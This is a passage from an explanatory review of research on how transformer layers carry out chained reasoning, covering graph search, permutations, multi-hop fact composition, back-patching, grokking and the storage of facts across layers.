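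Some models combined grouping with a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of two-object swaps. A few layers can compute the parity of the whole sequence, much as one layer can track whether a light switch is on. Parity rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then uses grouping to find the right one among the rest. In these models, probes could read the parity from early layers. In models that used grouping alone, probes could read it only from the final layer or not at all.

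Both kinds of model were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then got much worse. In models with the parity shortcut, predictions of the order became unreliable at shorter lengths than predictions of parity, and these models generally did worse on long sequences. The order of the training data alone could determine which procedure a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn pure grouping and those without pretraining tended to learn the parity shortcut, while GPT-2 models split about evenly.

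Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of models that applied one rearrangement per layer, or of models that used the constant-depth solution that theory allows for three objects. They caution that a procedure's signature is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses it, so the real mechanism may be messier than the idealised one.

### Planning an arithmetic solution

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied a task closer to ordinary reasoning. They generated grade-school word problems in which quantities depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom of a school. They trained GPT-2-style networks with 4 to 20 layers on these problems and their full written solutions. The networks therefore write out the arithmetic but do part of the planning internally. The training solutions contain only the quantities needed for the answer,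 and on problems like those in training, the network almost never computed an unnecessary one.

Deciding whether a quantity is needed to answer the question is a chained problem. If the answer depends on X, X on Y and Y on Z, then Z is three steps from the question. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict from each layer whether a quantity was needed. In a 20-layer network, probes on early layers were accurate for quantities close to the question, and accuracy for more distant ones, up to eight steps away, rose in later layers.

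Depth mattered more than parameter count. After training on problems with at most 21 operations, a network with 4 layers and a width of 1,920 solved 27.3% of problems with 32 operations. A network with 20 layers and a width of 576 solved 87.4%, with only about half as many parameters. Among the smaller networks, most of the gain came between 4 and 8 layers, where average accuracy over all tests rose from 72.2% to 90.3%. With 20 layers it was 94.0%.

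The evidence for the procedure itself is weaker than in the other studies, because Ye and colleagues used probes and did not intervene on the activations. Their probing method also adds the name of a quantity to the end of the prompt, and the network processes that name with all its layers. A successful probe may therefore detect a computation that the added name triggered. Ye and colleagues compared their results with an untrained network, which shows that the probe did not learn the task by itself, but not that the computation would happen without the added name.

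This matters for the paper's claim that the network computes which quantities depend on which before the question appears. If the claim is right, the dependencies it computes resemble the reachable sets in graph search.

The probes seem to detect information that the network uses. When the network wrote down an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually misclassified that quantity as necessary. Its accuracy on these quantities was only 17% to 49%, compared with about 90% or more overall. Ye and colleagues also warn against reading the layer pattern as one step per layer, since a single layer might carry out several steps.

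### Chains of facts in the weights

In all the tasks so far, the prompt contains the links of the chain, but Yao and colleagues trained networks to store the links in their weights. They invented 500 people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", and trained 12-layer GPT-2 networks from scratch on every individual fact and a sample of the $k$-hop questions. The test questions combined these facts in new ways. The people form five tiers of 100, and each relation leads from one tier to the next, so a random guess from the right tier is correct 1% of the time.

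The networks learned to answer the new questions almost perfectly, but the number of training questions they needed rose steeply with the number of hops. For two hops, 20,000 were enough. For three hops, accuracy was 4.9% with 100,000 and 94.6% with 200,000. For four hops, it was 6.3% with one million and 100% with two million. The sufficient training sets covered about 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the possible questions, respectively, so the networks did not simply memorise the answers. On a smaller set of 250 people and 10 relations, larger networks of up to about 770 million parameters needed the same amounts of data as the small one.

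The number of possible combinations of relations seems to be the main reason. When Yao and colleagues greatly reduced that number by allowing only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops.

They also varied the number of layers on the smaller set, with enough training data for a 12-layer network to succeed. These are the test accuracies:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
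|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

By a 90% standard, two hops take three layers, three hops take four, and four hops take five. This looks like one layer per hop plus one, but linear growth is hard to tell from logarithmic growth over so few hops. For chains in the prompt, the doubling construction of Sanford and colleagues takes three layers for two or three hops and four layers for four hops.

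The interventions are better evidence that the network resolves hops one after another. In a 12-layer network that answers four-hop questions, probes could read all the bridge entities only at the last token of the prompt. Yao and colleagues replaced the residual stream there with one from a question that differed only in the entity at one hop. Replacing the first entity had the most effect in layer 1 and hardly any later, because the network had already used it to find the second. Replacing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the remaining entities mattered in successively later layers. The number of layers used therefore grew with the number of hops, and most of the chain was finished well before layer 12.

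Yao and colleagues reduced the data needed by training first on two-hop questions, then adding three-hop and finally four-hop ones. This curriculum needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 easier ones, compared with two million without it. Training on the same questions mixed together from the start gave an accuracy of 3.7%. Patching during training suggests why the order matters. With the curriculum, the first hop's circuit formed first and the later ones built on it, whereas without it the circuits for the first three hops all appeared around step 17,000.

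### Layers that training leaves unused

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the easier questions. Their graphs are stars, with several branches of equal length leaving a central node. The prompt gives the last node of one branch, and the network must output that branch's first node. The researchers trained each network on branches of only one length, with no feedback on intermediate steps.

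A network with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned the task for branches of three nodes but not for four. Tracing back to the first node means following two edges in the first case and three in the second, so the network had more than enough layers for both. Adding more layers, heads or width did not help. Attention was spread evenly over the branches in networks that failed, but in networks that succeeded with three or more branches, it concentrated on the correct one and moved from the end towards the centre. Xu and colleagues observed these attention patterns but did not test them by intervention.

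During training, the networks first learned to name any neighbour of the centre. They then either discovered the full procedure or memorised the training graphs. Learning only part of the procedure did not help, because tracing two of three edges correctly gives no better answer than a guess. Saparov and colleagues' networks had an easier task, because their training data included short lookaheads, from which they learned a procedure that they could then extend.

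Fine-tuned language models showed the same gap between what they could learn and what they could carry out. The best of them learned branches of five nodes and could then handle up to eight without further training. When Xu and colleagues trained them directly on branches of six, seven or eight nodes, the models never did better than chance. So a model's failure to learn chains of a given length is poor evidence that it has too few layers for them.

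Extra layers help in some tasks. Rodkin, Orel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed networks ten rows of 20 binary cells, in which a hidden rule determined each new cell from five neighbouring cells in the row above. The network had to infer the rule, which never appeared in training, and predict the row one to four steps ahead. A four-layer network predicted one step with 95% accuracy, two steps with 40%, and three or four steps with less than 25%. Adding layers improved three-step prediction up to about 12 layers, but four-step prediction stayed poor even with 16, and widening the network made little difference. Starting from a network that could already predict one step did not solve the problem. Networks that learned to write out the intermediate rows were more than 90% accurate at up to four steps.

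Rodkin and colleagues did not look for the procedure inside their networks, so their results can't show whether the networks had too few layers or failed to learn how to use them. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that networks with 16 and 32 layers did no better on logic problems than one with 8 until training included an additional corrective objective, so in that case the training was clearly at fault.

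### Why some tasks lead to merging

The five studies with the clearest evidence about the procedure compare as follows:

| Study | Longest chain in training | Layers | Learned procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Longer than 5 edges | 6 | One edge per layer, then merging |
| Saparov and colleagues | Lookahead of 12 or 20 | 6 | Merging |
| Li, Guo and Andreas | 100 rearrangements | 12 | Merging, sometimes with parity |
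| Yao and colleagues | 4 hops | 12 | One hop after another |
| Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* | 5 edges | One block, repeated | One edge per repetition |

The length of the chain relative to the number of layers seems to explain much of this. Graph search and the rearrangements needed more steps than the network had layers, so a network that took one step per layer would have failed in training. The four-hop questions fitted easily into 12 layers. The tree network is the best evidence, because the same weights climbed one edge per layer when the path was short enough and merged stretches of longer paths.

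The architecture can also prevent merging. Chen's network applies one block repeatedly to determine whether a path connects two nodes. Each node can attend only to its direct neighbours, so information travels at most one edge per repetition, and the network needed exactly $N$ repetitions for a path of $N$ edges. Its accuracy was perfect up to eight edges but fell to chance at ten, even with more repetitions.

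Merging also needs room for the partial results, and facts in the weights have no token positions of their own. Lack of room can't fully explain the behavior of Yao and colleagues' networks, though, because even in the smallest GPT-2, a whole relation over 500 people would fit into one position's vector. In principle, the network could have combined "teacher" with "instructor" before it processed the person's name. The patching results give no sign that it did, since the MLP outputs at the relation words affected the answer only in layer 1. With at most four hops and 12 layers, there was little pressure on the network to learn anything more complicated.

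In the cell task, the partial results grow quickly as more steps are combined. A table for the one-step rule has 32 entries, one for each pattern of five cells. The two-step rule depends on nine cells and needs 512 entries, and the four-step rule depends on 17 cells and needs 131,072. Combining the rule with itself would save layers, but the table soon becomes too large to store. This may be why four-step prediction was hard, although Rodkin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

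## How a two-hop question is answered across the layers

Yao and colleagues' small networks resolved the hops of a question one after another. Researchers have also reported a three-stage pathway in pretrained language models, although these models could skip the intermediate step because their training text often contains the combined fact. With the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model identifies John Lennon in its early layers, at "Imagine", the last word of the first hop's phrase. In the middle layers, attention carries information from there to the last token, "is". In later layers, the model arrives at Yoko Ono at that position. If each lookup counts as one serial step, the used depth is two, however many layers the stages take up.

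### First evidence of an intermediate answer

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, including the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

Researchers tested for the first hop by applying the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recording the score of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the phrase so that it no longer described Wonder, using either "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model works out who the singer is, the original phrase should give Wonder a higher score. At the best layer of the 7B model, the original phrase gave the higher score for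 71% of prompts when the song changed and 63% when the relation changed, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 70B model reached 78% and 76%.

To test for the second hop, the researchers very slightly changed the residual stream at the same position, in the direction that most increases Wonder's score. They checked whether this moved the model's prediction towards its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, it did for 64% of prompts in the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model. Evidence for the first hop grew with model size, while evidence for the second stayed about the same.

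In the 7B model, both tests succeeded on up to 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. But two independent tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time, so the 46% figure adds little evidence that the hops work together.

Success rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. On prompts that ask for the national anthem of a country identified only by its president, the two tests succeeded 66% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and the test. In the 70B model, up to 12 of the 52 types had similarly strong results. Yang and colleagues describe their figures as a possible lower bound, because they looked for one particular pathway and changed one layer at a time. Their second test measures only the direction of a tiny change, so it can't show how much the answer depends on the bridge entity.

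### Where the bridge entity and the answer appear

A few months later, Biran and colleagues traced the layers at which each entity appears. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from the public database Wikidata and tested two Llama 2 models, two Llama 3 models and two Pythia models.

The researchers first removed queries that a model could answer by a shortcut. For the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they tested shortened versions. If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", it was probably guessing a famous person. If it gave the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it had linked the song directly to her. Between 70,000 and 74,000 queries remained for each model. This filter catches the simplest shortcuts, but a model could still have memorised an association triggered only by the song and the word "performer" together.

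Biran and colleagues then compared successes, where the model answered both the full query and the first hop correctly, with failures, where it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the full query wrong. After sampling to balance the types of bridge entity, they had 172 to 656 successes and 202 to 595 failures per model.

They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which the bridge entity or the answer could be decoded. To find out when information moves to the last token, they blocked attention from the end of the first hop to the last token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the output changed. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token directly. The table gives the mean layer for successes, followed by the mean for failures:

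| Model | Layers | Bridge entity at end of first hop | Information reaches last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 / 9.1 | 12.8 / 8.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 / 7.4 | 15.5 / 17.0 | 16.9 / 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 / 11.9 | 10.2 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 / 29.2 | 29.1 / 20.1 | 30.7 / 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 11.9 / 8.1 | 14.1 / 13.6 |
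| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 / 6.3 | 11.2 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 |

In the successes, the three stages occur in the expected order on average in all six models. In Llama 3 70B, all three averages fall between layers 27 and 31, so by this measure the chain is finished well before the middle of the stack. The answer dominates the output only later. In 48% of that model's successes, the predicted token ranked first in at least one MLP's own output, and the first such MLP was at layer 68 on average. In all six models, this happened more often with MLPs than with attention.

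The order of these averages doesn't establish the order within any one query, because the columns cover partly different queries. Each average includes only the queries for which decoding worked, which was 46% to 75% of successes for the bridge entity and 71% to 86% for the answer.

The criterion for decoding was also generous. The researchers pasted the vector from each layer into every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted the entity as present if any continuation named it. When pasted into a low layer, a vector might contain only "Lennon" and "spouse", and the layers above might supply "Yoko Ono". This may be why the correct answer could be decoded in 33% to 65% of the cases the model got wrong. If so, the second hop could happen in a later layer than the table suggests.

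In the successes of three models, the answer was decodable at the last token earlier, on average, than the bridge entity. For Llama 3 70B, the answer appeared there at layer 30.7 and the bridge entity at 35.2. If the model looks up Lennon's spouse at the last token, the order should be the opposite, with Lennon appearing before Ono. The different sets of queries could explain this, as could a bridge entity stored in a form that Patchscopes does not detect. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answer at the last token with the bridge entity at the end of the first hop, and found no reversal in two-hop questions but did find one in longer chains.

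### Back-patching

To test their suspicion that the first hop sometimes finishes too late, above the layers that hold the second fact, Biran and colleagues gave the intermediate result another chance to pass through the lower layers:

1. Run the prompt and save the vector at one position after some layer, such as layer 40.
2. Run the same prompt again, but replace the vector at the same position in a lower layer, such as layer 10, with the saved one.
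3. Let the forward pass continue from there and see what the model writes.

In this example, the result of layer 40 passes through about 30 layers a second time. This extends the longest chain of serial steps the model can do by about 30 layers, without changing the weights. Researchers don't need to know the bridge entity to use the method, because the patch comes from the model's own run on the same prompt.

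They tested patches at the end of the first hop and at the last token, and counted a failure as repaired if at least one pair of layers led to the correct answer. These are the shares of failures with such a pair:

| Model | Patch at end of first hop | Patch at last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
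| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had already tested the idea on a smaller scale, patching representations between layers in Vicuna 13B on 46 two-step questions for which the model had both facts. Patches into layers 6 to 16 worked best, and patches into late layers were ineffective. They interpreted this to mean that by the late layers the model had already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position.

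The percentages in the table are upper limits, because the researchers picked the successful patch after seeing the answers. An 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs of a source layer and a lower target layer, and a 32-layer model has 496. If each patch independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed in 39% of failures with 496 pairs and in 96% with 3,160. Neighbouring patches have similar effects, so luck should contribute much less than this. Measuring how much the extra layers help would require a comparison with the same number of patches that add no layers.

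The same problem affects the finding that back-patching kept 100% of the successes correct. A success counted as kept if any one patch left the answer intact, which is a very easy test to pass. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not practical for answering questions without a way to choose the layers in advance.

Luck probably doesn't explain all of the successful patches, because they were concentrated in particular layers. At the last token, most of them moved a vector from an upper layer to a lower one, as the hypothesis predicts. At the end of the first hop, most took their vector from the lower layers, where the model is still identifying the bridge entity. Those patches seem to give the model a second try at the first hop, rather than return an already identified "Lennon" to a layer that holds the fact about Lennon's marriage.

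*Back Attention* (2025) adds an attention step to the transformer. After a complete forward pass, this step uses queries from a lower layer to read the states of higher layers. The model adds the result to the input of the first layer and runs the forward pass again.

### Whether failures come from a late first hop

If lateness caused the failures, the bridge entity should appear later in failures than in successes. This is clear in three of the six models, where the difference is 3.0 layers in Llama 3 8B, 2.1 in Llama 3 70B and 1.3 in Pythia 12B. In Llama 2 7B the difference is only 0.2 layers, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in failures. The delay in Llama 3 70B also seems small for a model with 80 layers, unless the second fact is in exactly the layers the delay covers.

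Another possible explanation for the failures is that the last token may read from the first hop too soon, before its result is complete. In five of the six models, information reached the last token at an earlier layer in failures than in successes. In the failures of Llama 3 70B, it arrived at layer 20.1 on average, about nine layers before the bridge entity could be decoded.

However, some of the gap could come from the test itself, which was easier to pass when the model had answered incorrectly. In those cases, blocking attention only had to change the generated text in some way, whereas after a correct answer it had to make the answer wrong.

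*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested how two-hop accuracy depends on the layer at which the bridge entity becomes available. Shi gave models a two-hop question and replaced the vector at the end of the first hop's phrase with the model's own representation of the bridge entity, taken from a neutral sentence, "This is about" followed by the name. Patching layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B or layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from between 3% and 6% to between 20% and 26%, but patching late layers failed. Naming the entity in the question gave 22% to 34%, so the early patch recovered most of what was possible on this test.

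Shi also measured when the model stops relying on the bridge entity, by blocking all attention to it from a given layer upwards. Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, kept at least 90% of its correct answers if the block began at layer 24 or later. In Llama 3 8B, the corresponding layer was 18 of 32. The second hop therefore starts reading its input fairly early and continues for many layers.

This confirms one premise of the "too late" explanation, that a bridge entity is of little use if it arrives in the upper layers. It doesn't show that the bridge entity usually arrives late when models fail on their own. The 2024 evidence on that point is mixed, and there are other possible explanations for why back-patching works. *Layer-Order Inversion*, for example, explains it as restoring early recall of facts from the later hops.

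### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example of a two-hop circuit in a commercial model. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The bridge entity is Texas.

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace a computation from neuron to neuron. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLPs with 30 million *features*, units of which many correspond to a recognisable concept. Few features are active on any given input. For a single prompt, the researchers could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.

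In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital city. These features and the Texas features together raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

The model therefore uses a two-step route and a shortcut in the same forward pass. A single number for used depth can't describe this computation, because the longest route has two lookups but part of the score for "Austin" comes from one association. Evidence for one route, such as finding the bridge entity inside a model, also does not rule out the other.

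The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed about the same.

They then swapped the bridge entity. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give these results for five swaps:

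| Replacement for Texas | New answer | Probability | Injection strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97% | 2× |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% | 2× |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% | 8× |
| China | Beijing | 66% | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% | 8× |

Dallas was still in the prompt, so the two-step route can override the shortcut. But the intervention set the Texas features to minus two times their usual value and multiplied the new features by two or eight, which is stronger than anything that happens in normal use. The test shows that the model can use whatever state or country occupies the middle step, but it does not measure how much each route contributes without an intervention.

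The method also holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the last token attends to the right tokens. Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because the analysis worked on it, and they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later work makes it less likely that the circuit is an artifact of the substitute model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same kind of question through the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes a public tool for similar experiments. In its example, interrupting the "capital" step makes the model answer "Texas", the intermediate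 result.

### The swap test on more questions and newer models

Shi carried out a similar swap on 213 questions in three models. If a question asks for the head of state of a person's country, for example, replacing the vector for that country with one for Japan should make the model name Japan's head of state. The answer matched the new entity in 68% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 57% in Llama 3 8B and 58% in Qwen3-8B. This is much broader evidence than a handful of swaps on one prompt, and it suggests that the second hop often reads the bridge entity from that position.

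With their own facts, the same models correctly answered only 51%, 43% and 45% of the questions in this format. So a clean copy of a bridge entity worked better than the representation the models formed themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the swapped questions have different answers, but it suggests that a poor representation of the bridge entity causes some of the failures.

It can't be the only cause. Even with the clean copy in place, the models got about a third or more of the questions wrong, although they answered 86% to 91% of the second-hop questions correctly when asked them directly. Some failures must arise after the bridge entity is available.

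Other recent work has found the same order of stages. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong signs of the bridge entity at the position of the first relation by layer 5. In later layers, the probability of the final answer began to rise at the position of the second relation.

But having enough layers for two lookups does not guarantee that a model learns this pathway. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), a later part of the same series as Ye and colleagues' study, tested newly pretrained models on a very simple two-hop question about birth years. Most did little better than random guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and 500 tokens of unrelated background text removed most of the advantage even in those runs. Llama 3 and the Qwen models were trained on many times more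 text, which may be one reason they can combine about half of the facts they know.

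## Why known facts fail to combine: storage and training

Models often fail to combine the two facts in a two-hop question even when they can recall each one separately. The *storage account* attributes this failure to where a transformer stores its facts. A model can answer "The spouse of John Lennon is" using a copy of the fact in its lower layers, but for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it needs a copy above the layer where it identifies Lennon as the performer.

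Keeping only the higher copy wouldn't solve the problem. In "The birthplace of the spouse of John Lennon is", the marriage is the first hop, so the model has to find Ono early enough to look up where she was born. The layers of an ordinary transformer don't share weights, so a fact that is the first hop in some prompts and a later hop in others may have to be stored in two places.

### A second hop that forms late in training

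Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for this account in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random relations each, or 40,000 facts in total. They trained an eight-layer network on every fact individually and on about 274,000 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts. The network therefore saw the other 2,000 facts only on their own.

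After about 14,000 steps, the network had learned more than 99% of its training examples, but it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions that combined the same facts. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on the new questions was almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching to see what had changed. In the finished network, the lower layers find the bridge entity, which is readable at the first relation's position by layer 5, and the upper layers combine it with the second relation. The bridge entity was already readable there before grokking, but replacing that state had little effect on the answer. The network had probably memorised its answers at that point, and the second hop formed later.

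The change may have happened because the two-hop circuit requires less storage than memorisation. Memorising everything means storing 40,000 facts and 274,000 answers. The circuit needs one copy of each fact in the lower layers and at most one more in the upper layers, so at most 80,000 in total. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favours the more compact solution. Consistent with this explanation, the network generalised sooner with stronger weight decay or more two-hop questions per fact. Adding entities while keeping that ratio fixed did not change how soon it generalised.

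The long training may not be essential. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network can form this kind of circuit without grokking, and that it can also grok without using one.

### Facts that appear only on their own

After 2 million training steps, Wang and colleagues' network still had zero accuracy on combinations of the 2,000 facts it had seen only individually. The first hop worked, since the correct bridge entity was present at layer 5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers did not contain the second fact because no training question had required it there.

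*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used almost the same setup but also tested mixed pairs, in which one fact had appeared in training only on its own and the other had been combined with other facts. The network eventually did well when the uncombined fact came first but stayed near chance when it came second, so the failure is specific to the second hop.

The requirement also seems to apply to each fact separately. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) removed certain facts from the second position in all training questions. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts there, although it had seen them in other roles. It learned sooner to answer questions whose second fact had often appeared there during training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) found a similar failure in models, using a dataset of 100,000 people.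 For a held-out group, models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they rarely answered "What is the birthday of X's friend?" correctly.

### Comparing two facts, and sharing weights

Wang and colleagues also trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age. This takes two facts, but neither lookup has to wait for the other. After grokking, the network could compare values it had seen only individually. Its lower layers retrieved both values at the same time, each at its own entity's position, and its upper layers compared them. One copy of each fact in the lower layers was enough. Two-hop questions also take two facts, so the contrast between the tasks suggests that the difficulty lies in doing one lookup after another.

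If missing copies are the problem, sharing weights between layers should help. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers of their network the same weights as the first four, so that every fact in the lower half was also in the upper half. The network then began to combine facts it had seen only individually, though this took much longer to learn than combining facts it had practised combining.

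*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* gives figures for the same kind of sharing. The table shows accuracy on questions whose second fact the network had never practised as a second hop:

| Network and data | Only the first fact practised | Neither fact practised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented symbols | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented symbols | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata questions | 79% | 66% |
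| Llama-style, Wikidata questions | 74% | 62% |

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports similar success with networks that repeat their layers. Extra repetitions at test time also let these networks follow deeper chains, although too many repetitions hurt performance on the hardest questions.

### What a second copy costs

Storing a second copy of a fact takes up space in the weights. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) uses this limit to infer how networks store the facts for two-hop questions.

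For $N$ people with $R$ relations each, a single copy of the facts takes $NR\log_2 N$ bits. Storing the answer to every two-hop question separately takes $NR^2\log_2 N$. With 10,000 people and 17 relations, the requirements are roughly:

| What the network stores | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 2.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Each fact twice | 4.5 million | 2.3 million |
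| Every two-hop answer | 38 million | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people. When the networks had to answer immediately, the amount they learned best fitted the limit of 2 bits per parameter if each fact was counted twice. When they wrote out the intermediate person's name first, they learned more than they could have if each fact were stored twice, and came close to the limit for storing each fact once. This makes sense because the written name re-enters the network at the first layer, so the network can use the same copy again.

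The limit is uncertain because these networks reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and results were less consistent for 12-layer networks than for 4-layer ones. But tests on new questions led to the same conclusion. Without written reasoning, the networks could answer new questions only if each fact had appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions.

Linear probes did not detect this. The bridge entity was no easier to read in networks that had learned to combine facts than in networks that had memorised their answers. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a network skips the intermediate step.

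Limited capacity can also keep a network from learning to combine facts. In one version of the data, with four relations per person, each two-hop answer had 2.5 times as much influence on the training loss as a single fact. Small networks memorised two-hop answers until they ran out of capacity and hardly learned the individual facts. They had enough capacity to store the individual facts and combine them, but to reach that solution they would first have had to lose some of the memorised answers.

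In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), networks with and without loops both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping does not add storage capacity. It should help instead by letting the network use one copy of a fact for either hop.

Storage space is less likely to be the main constraint in large models. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Such a model probably has room for second copies of many facts, but training still has to store those copies.

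### Invented facts in pretrained models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested models already trained on ordinary text. They first posted the paper as *The Two-Hop Curse*, which gave the failure its common name. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about 693 invented couples, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have memorised the combinations from earlier training.

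For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the individual facts, each in 30 phrasings. The models learned these facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, all four models performed at chance. The two open models gave the correct city no higher probability than a city from another question.

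The storage account predicts this failure, because the birthplaces in the test had never appeared as second hops in training. The models were also trained on few two-hop questions, only one for every two facts among the 450 couples. Wang and colleagues' network was trained on about seven two-hop questions per fact.

Balesni and colleagues found three conditions in which models did better:

- **Both facts in the same training document.** Llama 3 8B then answered some questions correctly. Its accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two sentences, and with ten other couples it was back at chance. Balesni and colleagues note that this training can link Russ directly to Showing, so the model may be using a shortcut.
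- **Both facts in the prompt.** The same model, without fine-tuning, did better than chance even with facts about ten other couples mixed in.
- **One invented fact and one natural fact.** The researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked when that language was released or who created it. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% correctly without written reasoning. It answered about 65% of the questions about the real entities when asked directly.

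The last result is the best evidence that pretrained models can combine separately learned facts, because no shortcut from Nadia to the creator of Scala could have existed. Balesni and colleagues were surprised by the result and did not explain it. It fits the storage account, since the invented fact only has to work as a first hop, and the model may have learned during pretraining to use the natural fact as a second hop.

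Two attempted fixes for the fully invented facts failed. In the first, Balesni and colleagues trained layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, so that the facts were in the right order. Accuracy stayed near chance. They point out that if each fact were stored in one random layer, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck. If order were the only obstacle, accuracy would therefore be around 50% even without the fix.

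The second fix added a training objective that pushed the state at the end of the first hop's phrase towards the bridge entity. The model learned to move the state this way for the training questions but not for new ones.

### A bridge entity in the wrong form

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the form of the bridge entity is the problem. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to compute a vector that produces the word "Hay". To look up Hay's birthplace, it needs a vector that works as the input to another lookup, and the two vectors may differ.

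Shi provides evidence for this in pretrained models. After fine-tuning on a fact such as a person's new citizenship, Qwen2.5-7B could state the new country. But in two-hop questions, its internal state at the phrase referring to that country was no closer to its representation of the new country than before fine-tuning. Replacing that state with the model's normal representation of the new country raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second hop could already work when given the right input.

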